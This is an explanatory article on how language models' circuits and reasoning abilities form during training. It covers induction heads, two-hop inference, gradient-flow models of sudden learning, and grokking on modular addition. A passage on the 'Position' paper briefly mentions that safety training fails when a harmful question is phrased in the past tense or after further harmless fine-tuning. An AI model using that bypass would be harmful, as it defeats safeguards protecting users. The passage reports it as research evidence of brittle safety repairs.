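# Learning-dynamics experiments as evidence about how language models reason

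## How a claim about a mechanism becomes a prediction about training

The learning dynamics of a language model are the changes in its behaviour and internal computations during training. Researchers study them partly to test explanations of how such models reason. An explanation that assigns jobs to parts of the model implies that those parts formed at some point in training, from some data, and that the behaviour should not have appeared without them. Experimenters can check these implications. Most experiments so far concern small models, or component skills such as copying a word from earlier in a text, which limits what they can establish about the large models in commercial use.

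### How a language model computes and learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model assigns "sugar" a high probability. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers usually report the average loss over many tokens, which can hide a sudden improvement in a skill that affects only a few of them.

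Training begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. For each batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody specifies which internal computations should result. As a rule, a part of the model develops only if a small change to it would lower the loss given the current state of all the other parts. Many predictions about the order of learning depend on this rule. Researchers follow the process by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments.

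Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum, known as the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. For any one layer,

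stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position so far, and converts these scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position, so the queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, the MLP often recalls facts.

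### Circuits and the tests for them

A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described at a stated level of detail. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out a mechanism, such as two attention heads and the route between them through the residual stream.

Researchers can look for such things with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations (the numbers inside the model while it processes a text). Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, and a powerful probe may have learned to compute the answer itself.

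Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a component. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to name the city. Ablation is a cruder test in which the researcher removes a component or sets its output to zero and observes what fails.

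A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when a researcher disrupts everything outside the circuit. Small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

The best-studied circuit in language models is the induction circuit. Its central part is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose that a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, and that each name is one token. In the usual notation the text is A B ... A, and the model should predict B. The computation has five steps, which follow the division in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024):

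1. At the position of B, a "previous-token head" in an early layer attends to the position just before, which holds A.
2. This head copies a representation of A into the residual stream at B. The stream there now contains two items, the token B itself and the fact that A preceded it.
3. In a later layer, the induction head reads the right item for each purpose. It builds its query from the current token, which is the second A, its keys from the previous-token information, and its values from the tokens themselves.
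4. The query at the second A matches the key at B, because both encode A. Most of the attention weight therefore falls on the position of B.
5. The head copies B from there to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys come from tokens shifted one place back, so a search for A ends on the token after A. The circuit therefore needs two attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A share no information until the previous-token head has acted, so they cannot match before then. A model with one attention layer can still learn that certain tokens tend to go together, but it must store each association in its weights.

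The induction circuit stores no associations of that sort and works as well for random tokens as for "Marie Curie". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it content-agnostic. Elhage and colleagues tested their account by giving a two-layer model random sequences repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such sequences. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the same test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of that token.

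That definition describes what the head does, and more than one mechanism can satisfy it. Elhage and colleagues note that a different algorithm can produce the same copying in models whose residual stream contains explicit position information. Ablation shows how much a model's performance depends on the heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on models that had learned to predict synthetic sequences from the prompt. Zeroing all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its performance but stayed above chance, so some other part of it could evidently perform part of the task without them.

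### Three abilities that go by the name of reasoning

The literature uses "reasoning" for at least three abilities, including some that may not seem like reasoning, such as copying "Curie" after "Marie". Evidence about one of these abilities does not transfer to the others without further argument.

Inference from patterns in the prompt is a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses examples or patterns in the prompt to perform a task without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues named induction heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which B is more likely to follow A if it followed A before. They measure in-context learning broadly, as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A strongly negative score means the additional text helped a lot, but we can't tell from the score how it helped, since a model could gain just from identifying the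 topic.

Implicit reasoning means answering a multi-step question without writing out the intermediate steps. The usual test is a multi-hop question, which requires chaining two or more facts. An example from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to get from Tesla to 86 to radon before it produces its first word. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-hop questions correctly and 34% of three-hop questions. The ability is much weaker in smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that it barely appears in models of 8 billion parameters after training on a trillion tokens.

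A chain of thought consists of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this explicit reasoning. Once the model has written an intermediate result such as "86", that token is part of the input and all the layers run again with the number available, so each pass needs to look up only one fact instead of chaining several. A model that also chains two facts within each written step could reason twice as deep with a chain of the same length, as *Physics of Language Models* observes.

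### Four kinds of prediction

A hypothesis about the mechanism behind any of these abilities can yield predictions about the order in which the mechanism's parts form during training, when they form, what data they depend on, and what happens if one is blocked. The induction circuit illustrates each kind of prediction.

The matching step can't work until the previous-token head has copied the information to be matched. Since gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss immediately, the previous-token head should form first. This prediction depends on an assumption about training as well as on the proposed mechanism. Both parts might be weakly present at the start and strengthen each other, in which case no clear order would appear even if the account of the finished circuit is correct.

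If a behaviour depends on a mechanism, it should improve when the last necessary part of that mechanism forms. To test this, researchers compare emergence points, the training steps or token counts at which the circuit and the skill each pass a stated threshold. Sometimes they find a phase change, a rapid change in loss or behaviour after a stretch of little visible progress. They may also follow a progress measure, a quantity that tracks the circuit's formation, often before behaviour changes.

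When a mechanism and an ability emerge at the same time, that alone is weak evidence that one causes the other, because so much changes at once early in training. Trott and a co-author therefore included ablation in their study of how models settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In a model of 14 million parameters, certain heads attended more to the clarifying word as the model got better at identifying the meaning. Ablating those heads had no effect at the earliest checkpoints, when the model could not yet do the task, but impaired performance later. Ablation did less harm in larger models because several heads overlapped in function.

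An induction circuit lowers the loss only on text in which sequences recur, so training on text without repetition should not produce one. A model stores an association between two tokens only if that pair occurs often enough in the training data. Testing the model on a pair that never occurred together in training can therefore distinguish the two mechanisms, because only an induction circuit could complete the pair after it appeared earlier in the prompt.

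If a behaviour needs a particular part of the model in order to develop, blocking that part from forming should prevent or delay the behaviour. An experimenter can block a part by choosing an architecture with no room for it, or by clamping, which means holding chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. Ablating a finished model cannot replace this experiment. It establishes, as Barez and colleagues put it, that a head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. Olsson and colleagues addressed the causal question by altering the architecture so that the circuit could form more easily. Blocking also has a weakness, because a model deprived of one route may find another. If the behaviour still appears, the experimenter learns that the part is dispensable, but not whether an undisturbed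 model uses it.

### A worked example: 1,000 people and 10 relations

In an invented world of 1,000 people, each person has 10 relations, such as mother, boss and best friend, and each relation points to one other person. That gives 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 single facts. A two-hop question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" combines a person with two relations, so there are 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 such questions.

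A model could answer them all from a lookup table with 100,000 separate entries. It could also chain facts, finding that Bob's mother is Alice and then that Alice's boss is Mary. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025), whose analysis this example follows, points out that a transformer runs through its layers only once. By the time it has found Alice, it cannot return to the layers that supplied that fact to look up her boss. It may therefore have to store the facts twice, in earlier layers for the first hop and in later layers for the second. Only a system that can apply the same layers again could store them just once.

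Suppose that a researcher trains a model on part of this world and then asks about Bob's mother's boss. Each design leads to a definite prediction, if everything but the stored facts works perfectly:

| What the training data contained | Lookup table | Chaining with two stores | Chaining with one reusable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | correct | correct | correct |
| Other two-hop questions that begin with Bob's mother, and others that end with Alice's boss | wrong | correct | correct |
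| Both facts, but only as one-hop questions | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Only one of the two facts | wrong | wrong | wrong |

All three designs predict high accuracy on questions from the training data and failure when a fact is missing, so neither result helps the researcher determine which design the model has. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio is one and the odds do not change.

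Held-out questions distinguish a lookup table, which should get about one in a thousand right by guessing, from a chaining circuit, which should get most of them right. But if the researcher hides 10,000 questions at random, nearly all of them fall in the second row of the table, because each fact still occurs in other two-hop questions. To tell whether the model has two stores of facts or one, the researcher must remove every two-hop question that uses a given fact and leave only its one-hop version. Johnston and colleagues built seven held-out sets for this reason. They also assigned relations at random, so that no regularity in the family trees could serve as a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts to rule out memorized answers in models already trained on much of the internet.

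Model size provides a separate test. Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Storing the single facts takes roughly 100,000 bits, storing two copies of them takes 200,000, and storing the full table takes a million. Earlier research had found that well-trained transformers store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the table would take about 500,000 parameters and the two-store circuit about 100,000, not counting those used for the names and for reading the question. A model with 200,000 parameters that answers everything correctly is therefore unlikely to have stored the full table. This inference depends on the storage rate, which Johnston and colleagues measured at about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own one-hop runs. Their models, which had at most 15 million parameters, fitted the two-store account best.

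These designs also imply different courses of training. With a lookup table, accuracy on trained questions can rise while accuracy on held-out questions stays at one in a thousand throughout training. With chaining, the two should rise together once the model has learned the facts and the connection between them. Clamping the activations that carry "Alice" should prevent a chaining circuit from forming but should not affect a table. The order in which the model learns is less useful for telling the designs apart. Chaining implies that the model learns single facts before it can answer two-hop questions, but a model that is filling in a table may well show the same order, because 10,000 facts take less time to memorize than 100,000 answers. A real model may also have both a partial table and a partial circuit, in which case its scores would fall between the predictions.

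### The case for studying training, and its opponents

Most research on model internals examines finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a mistake. They criticise the habit of "fixing it in post", in which developers use more training to correct behaviour they dislike in a trained model, without asking why it arose.

One of their examples shows how studying only the finished model can lead researchers to credit its parts with functions they do not have. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, and researchers thought they were a promising way to interpret the models. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and a study of training then explained them as a remnant of its early stage.

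Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by three increasingly difficult capabilities. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run finishes and ideally before it starts. They should be able to intervene when a run is heading toward an undesirable result. Eventually they should be able to design training by choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. For prediction, the example to follow is the scaling law, a formula that forecasts a model's final loss from its size and computing budget.

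Biderman and colleagues also describe a test of a prediction about training that they consider good scientific practice. Researchers working with Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with refined methods found one. This is good practice provided that the refinements had a justification other than the wish to rescue the hypothesis.

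One of several opposing views the paper lists is that nobody needs a theory as long as systems keep improving through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs. Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work, but argue that developers cannot anticipate failures without predictive theories, and that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. They point to safety training that fails when a user phrases a harmful question in the past tense, or after the model is trained further on harmless data. These cases show that the repairs are brittle, but they do not yet show that a theory of training would produce more robust ones. The paper describes progress towards such a theory as "real but uneven".

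Biderman and colleagues largely agree that safety work cannot wait for deeper understanding while companies are already deploying models, and they present the study of training as a supplement to short-term safeguards. They are more critical of the idea that AI systems could do the research themselves without having to produce insight that humans can follow. They think this would yield better models faster but leave the models' failures just as poorly understood.

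The objection most relevant to explanations of reasoning is that neural networks are too complex for theory, or their training too random. Biderman and colleagues answer that an approximate theory can still be useful, and that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to study random processes. They cite scaling laws and regularities in memorization as evidence that training has predictable features. This evidence answers the claim that nothing about training is predictable, but it gives less support to explanations of mechanisms, because a scaling law forecasts average loss without describing the computations that produce it. Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a working recipe by trying enough configurations, without understanding either. They regard prediction and control as necessary but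 not sufficient signs of understanding.

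## Mathematical models of how circuits form

Nobody can solve by hand the equations that govern the training of a full transformer. Theorists instead study a much smaller system, derive how gradient descent changes it, and check whether a trained transformer behaves in the same way. They often replace the small steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, in which every weight moves continuously. For a weight w and a loss L,

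dw/dt = −∂L/∂w,

so a weight moves fast where the loss is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

### Parts that multiply

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues used a model of this kind to explain why induction heads appear suddenly. They supposed that a circuit has three parts and that its output is the product of the three. Their parts are vectors, but single numbers behave in much the same way. If a, b and c are the strengths of the parts and the correct output is 1, the loss is

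L = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient flow gives

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc
db/dt = (1 − abc) × ac
dc/dt = (1 − abc) × ab.

The first factor in each equation is the remaining error. The second is the product of the other two parts, which determines how much changing the part being updated would affect the output. If b and c are both 0.01, a grows at a rate of only about 0.0001, even though the error is close to its maximum.

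Parts that start equal stay equal, so if all three start at 0.01, the single equation dx/dt = x²(1 − x³) describes them all. While x is small, the solution is close to x = 1/(100 − t). After 90 time units each part has reached only 0.1, the product is 0.001, and the loss has barely fallen from its starting value of 0.5. The product passes one half at about t = 99. Nearly all the visible improvement happens within three or four of the roughly 100 time units that learning takes.

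Fixing c at 1 changes the equation to dx/dt = x(1 − x²). The two remaining parts now grow exponentially from the start and take about ln(100) ≈ 4.6 time units. If b and c are both fixed at 1, then da/dt = 1 − a, so the remaining error shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every unit of time, with no plateau.

| Parts still to be learned | Time until the product reaches ½, starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.001 |
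|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Three | 99 | 999 |
| Four | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The plateau comes from a saddle point at a = b = c = 0, where the loss is flat in every direction, although it would fall if all three parts grew together. No part lowers the loss appreciably until the others are in place, so gradient descent strengthens all of them very slowly. Singh and colleagues show that moving a small distance ε from this point lowers the loss in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² for two parts, so each extra part lengthens the plateau. A plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore suggests parts that are useless alone.

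However, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for such parts. A single weight that entered the output as a cube, with loss ½(1 − a³)², would follow the same curve three times as fast, so we can't count the parts of a circuit from its loss. Different circuits can also produce the same curve. Singh and colleagues trained transformers to choose the correct label from two in the prompt. A head can do this by attending to the correct label and copying it, but the model can also copy both labels and use a head to subtract the wrong one. When the researchers forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, the loss still fell along a smooth exponential, as it did when they forced a head to attend to the correct one.

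Grokking is another source of sudden improvement. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes it, for multi-hop questions, as a process in which a more efficient general circuit gradually replaces a memorizing one. The sudden improvement appears on unseen questions after the model has memorized its training examples, whereas the product model predicts a plateau in the training loss.

The product model makes a more specific prediction, that the circuit in the example above should form about twenty times faster if one part is supplied ready-made. A cubed weight has no separate part to supply. This idea motivated Singh and colleagues to clamp parts of an induction circuit while a transformer trained. The product model does not predict the order in which the parts are learned, though, because the squares of a, b and c all grow at the same rate, 2abc(1 − abc), so the parts rise together.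 Predicting an order requires a model of attention.

### Which part of an induction circuit forms first

Two analyses of gradient descent contradict the natural expectation that the previous-token head forms first.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the prompt. The best method is to look at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. For example, if the current symbol in a two-symbol chain is 1, and a 2 followed 8 of the 10 earlier 1s, the best estimate of the probability that a 2 comes next is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. An induction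 head that averages over all its matches can compute this. A cruder method is to count how often each symbol has occurred overall.

The transformers first gave all symbols equal probability, moved quickly to the crude method, stayed there for a long plateau and then switched abruptly to the better one. To explain this, Edelman and colleagues analysed a reduced model with two sets of weights. One set determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other determines which symbols the second layer matches. They left out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one, and worked out the first two steps of gradient descent from a uniform start for chains with two symbols. After one step, the second layer already favours matching each symbol with itself, but the first layer mostly favours the current position when it should favour the previous one. The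 previous position becomes dominant only in the second step, once the second layer's matching gives the first layer a useful signal.

In the reduced model, the second layer did learn first, but the evidence from real transformers was less clear. There was better evidence for a stranger prediction, that on its way to the solution the first layer would come to favour looking back an odd number of positions (one, three, five), although only the position one back is useful. This is because in chains that tend to alternate, such as 1 2 1 2 1 2, the symbol three back has the same relation to the current symbol as the one just before it, while the symbol two back is misleading. In chains that tend to repeat a symbol, the symbols at all these distances tend to match the current one. Averaged over both kinds of chain, odd distances help and even ones roughly cancel out. Edelman and colleagues saw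 this pattern in the transformer's position weights shortly before the second drop in loss. It is hard to see why a rival account would predict this pattern, so it is much better evidence for the theory than the loss curve.

The theory explains the plateau less well. The reduced model spends little or no time on the crude method, even though it can represent that method. When Edelman and colleagues altered the training chains so that overall symbol counts carried no information, transformers learned faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The crude solution apparently delays the better one, so the plateau seems to have a cause other than missing parts. The proof that two training steps reach the right solution also depends on a special setup in which the second step uses only the most informative chains.

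*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives an order for a different task. The prompt lists N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item, whose label the model must produce. The analysis assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data look the same after any rotation. Under these conditions the weights never leave a space of 19 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. In experiments only three of the 19 grew large, and together they make up an induction head:

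- α is the strength with which each label attends to the item before it.
- β is the strength with which the repeated item is matched to the item stored at each label.
- γ is the strength with which the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

γ emerges first, then β, and finally α, the previous-token part. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the prompt and returns an average of its contents. The correct label makes up about 1/N of this average, which is enough to train γ in a time proportional to N. The untrained first layer also retrieves a little of each label's own item. The signal for β is the product of these two small fractions, about 1/N², so β takes a time proportional to N². Once γ and β are in place, α receives a strong signal and forms quickly. For long prompts, doubling the number of pairs should make the circuit take about four times as long to form. This exponent is derived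 mathematically, unlike those that researchers have fitted to measured emergence points.

The proof of the timing also assumes that only the three weights can change, that all the input vectors are orthogonal, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Training runs on synthetic data agreed with the predicted times, and removing the other 16 weights changed little except to speed up the process slightly. An ordinary attention-only transformer also ended up with the same three-part structure. None of this involved natural text, in which the distance between repetitions varies. The paper hypothesizes that words which occur in bursts may shorten the effective context and so help induction heads form.

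### How attention finds the right position

In a Markov chain, the first layer only has to attend to the previous position. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a more general task in which each symbol depends on one earlier position, its parent. A hidden graph fixes the parents for all sequences, while the probabilities change from one sequence to the next. To solve the task, the first layer has to learn the graph.

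They prove that gradient descent can do this because the gradient measures how strongly positions depend on each other. For a position and its parent, the gradient is proportional to the χ² mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y)) − 1,

which is zero if X and Y are independent. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain, so no other position receives a larger gradient than the parent. For example, a two-symbol chain that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 contributes 0.64 to the gradient for the previous position and 0.51 to the gradient for the position before that. Attention to the parent grows faster from the start, and its lead widens until it takes nearly all the attention.

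The gradient is also multiplied by the initial strength of the second layer's matching, so if that strength were zero, the first layer would receive no signal, as in the product model. Nichani and colleagues therefore start the second layer with a little of the correct matching, then train the first layer, and then the second. The proof assumes this order, so it does not contradict the analyses in which the second layer learns first. It also fixes most of the other weights and requires long sequences.

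The researchers also trained two-layer transformers on several diagrams without fixing those weights, and the first layer's attention came to match the diagram each time. This supports the theory, but some agreement was to be expected because the structure of the trained weights had also guided the design of the simplified model. When each symbol had several parents, the trained models used a separate head for each parent. The proof does not cover this case, which would require showing how heads that start out alike come to specialize.

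### Two-hop inference in context

Matching and copying from the prompt is a single step of inference. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied two steps, such as working out that A is C's grandfather because A is B's father and B is C's father. They replaced the names with arbitrary tokens and mixed five such chains in every prompt. Each prompt ended with the A of one chain, and the model had to supply that chain's C. The other four chains were distractions. They then trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer.

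In roughly the first 400 steps, the model learned to guess among the five possible end points. A uniform guess among them has a loss of 1.6, compared with 3.4 for a uniform guess among all 30 tokens in the vocabulary. The model could distinguish end points from middle terms because B occurs twice, once after A and once before C, and the two occurrences make opposite contributions to the output that cancel, while C occurs only once and keeps its contribution. Accuracy jumped to nearly 100% around step 800, by which point the model used a mechanism that Guo and colleagues call sequential query. In the first layer, each token copies the one it depends on, so that B carries a record of A and C carries a record of B. In the second layer, the A at the end of the prompt attends to the B that carries a matching record and copies it. In the third layer, the copied B attends to C in the same way.

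To test whether sequential query caused the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced it to three numbers, α, β and γ, one for each layer, an approach that Gautam Reddy had earlier used for induction heads. They approximate the attention that a position with score u receives in competition with M positions of score zero as S(u, M) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M). The attention in the three layers is then

w₁ = S(α, N)
w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N)
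w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N),

and the loss falls as w₃ rises. The products inside the brackets work much like those in the product model. If α, β and γ start at zero and N is 23, the length of the sequences, then w₁w₂ is about 0.0009, and a change in γ has almost no effect.

In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then changed abruptly along with all three numbers. Guo and colleagues conclude that guessing causes the early, gradual improvement, which was absent from the simulation, and that sequential query causes the jump. The simulation shows that sequential query can produce a jump without earlier guessing, but it can't rule out other mechanisms because it contains only that one.

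Earlier theorists had constructed a plausible alternative, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head. In this design, C first collects A by way of B, and the final A then matches C directly. Its steps also depend on each other, so it would presumably produce a similar loss curve. The trained transformer's attention patterns, not its loss, showed that it had learned sequential query. This is a little surprising, because the double induction head needs far fewer layers for long chains.

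The researchers then tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model. A single distracting chain halved the probability that the model gave to the right answer, as if it were guessing between the two chains. They predicted that if fine-tuning switched the model to sequential query, training with one distracting chain would prepare it for several. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, the model gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. But the double induction head would generalize equally well, and the test measured only answers, so it does not show which mechanism the model learned.

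### Continuous chains of thought

A model that writes out its reasoning has to commit to one token at a time. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its output vector back in as the next input, without converting it to a token. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed how a model learns to use such vectors to search a network. The prompt lists one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidates, and the model must decide which candidate is reachable from the start. One solution is to keep a mixture, or superposition, of all the nodes reached so far and extend it by one link at each step, so that the model never has to choose between branches. Each training example shows only one path, so it is not obvious why training should produce this solution.

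The analysis follows one quantity, μ, which measures how strongly the current vector attends to links that begin at a node it already contains. If μ is close to zero, all links receive similar attention and the search makes no progress. If μ is very large, the mixture concentrates on the nodes with the most incoming links and may lose the right branch. Under gradient flow,

dμ/dt = constant × (d − F(μ)).

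Here d is the number of links that lead from the nodes already reached to the next node on the demonstrated path. F(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the model's current predictions, and it rises with μ. The value of μ stops growing when F(μ) equals d. If the demonstrated node has one such link and another node has two, μ settles at a finite value. It grows without limit if no other node has more links than the demonstrated one, or if training rewards every reachable node instead of a single path. Training on a single path can therefore preserve the mixture, even though it is the narrower signal.

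The proof assumes that the first layer already works, that attention has no softmax, and that the previous vector gives equal weight to every node reached. It also treats the training set as relabelled copies of a single graph. Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer with far fewer restrictions, which reached 96.2% accuracy on test problems. As a stand-in for μ, they measured how much higher the attention scores were for links at the edge of the search than for other links. The difference levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data. When they rewarded all reachable nodes, the difference kept rising to much higher values.

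The comparison between the two rewards matters because attention scores can level off for other reasons, as they did in the same experiment. The theory predicts that two further strengths grow without limit in the final stage, when the model picks its answer, but their measured counterparts stopped growing after about five passes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on the answer also alters the earlier search, which their theory holds constant.

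### Theories from 2026

More recently, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of the 19-dimensional analysis from a single task to a class of problems that includes both Markov-style prediction from the prompt and multi-hop reasoning. It proves that the training of attention models on this class can stay within a space described by a few interpretable coordinates. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) applies a similar analysis to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. It proves that a written chain of reasoning can emerge from such training, but only with suitable data.

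*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows how a model can fail to learn a circuit that it has the capacity to implement. The circuit makes two hops, and its first layer must attend to the preceding token. In ordinary next-token prediction, the first layer's gradient comes only through the second layer, which is still untrained. This gradient moves attention away from the preceding token and spreads it over the rest of the context. Training the model to also predict a further token adds a loss that bypasses the second layer. The first layer can then learn to attend to the preceding token, and the second layer can build on that. This obstacle cannot apply to all two-hop circuits, since the three-layer transformer of Guo and colleagues learned one from ordinary prediction of the answer.

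## Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic and multi-step questions

Other researchers simplify the data instead of simplifying the network as theorists do. They train a small transformer from scratch on invented examples, so they know which facts the training data contains and in what form, and can predict which new questions the model should fail if it reasons in a particular way.

### Addition on a circle

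Much of this work began with models trained to compute remainders. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and soon answered all of these correctly, but it got most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, an example of grokking.

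By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes. It places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For each number a it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The network then combines a and b with an identity from school trigonometry,

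cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the matching one for the sine. Finally it gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only if c is the correct remainder.

Division by 7 is easier to follow. The sum 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2, and the seven candidates get these scores:

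| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The closest wrong answers are different at each frequency, so adding the three rows widens the gap to 3.5. With 113 candidates, a single frequency would be nearly useless, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the correct answer 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

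A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

### Progress that the test score hides

Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them at earlier checkpoints. The outputs for all pairs (a, b) can be expressed as a sum of waves, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. This gave them two progress measures:

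- Restricted loss is the loss that remains when only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are kept. It is low if the circular circuit can do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are deleted and everything else is kept. It is low if the network can answer from memory, because memorized answers are spread over all frequencies and lose little when a few disappear.

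| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 passes, the network shifted from memorized answers to the circuit with no visible sign of this in the training or test loss. Over that period, deleting the key frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums. Test accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed, when the network discarded the memorized answers, which had presumably been interfering with the circuit.

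Weight decay probably caused the change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions that need only small weights. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more steeply during cleanup. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measures to forecast the jump, because they had to finish training to learn which frequencies mattered and had no threshold for predicting when the jump would occur. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

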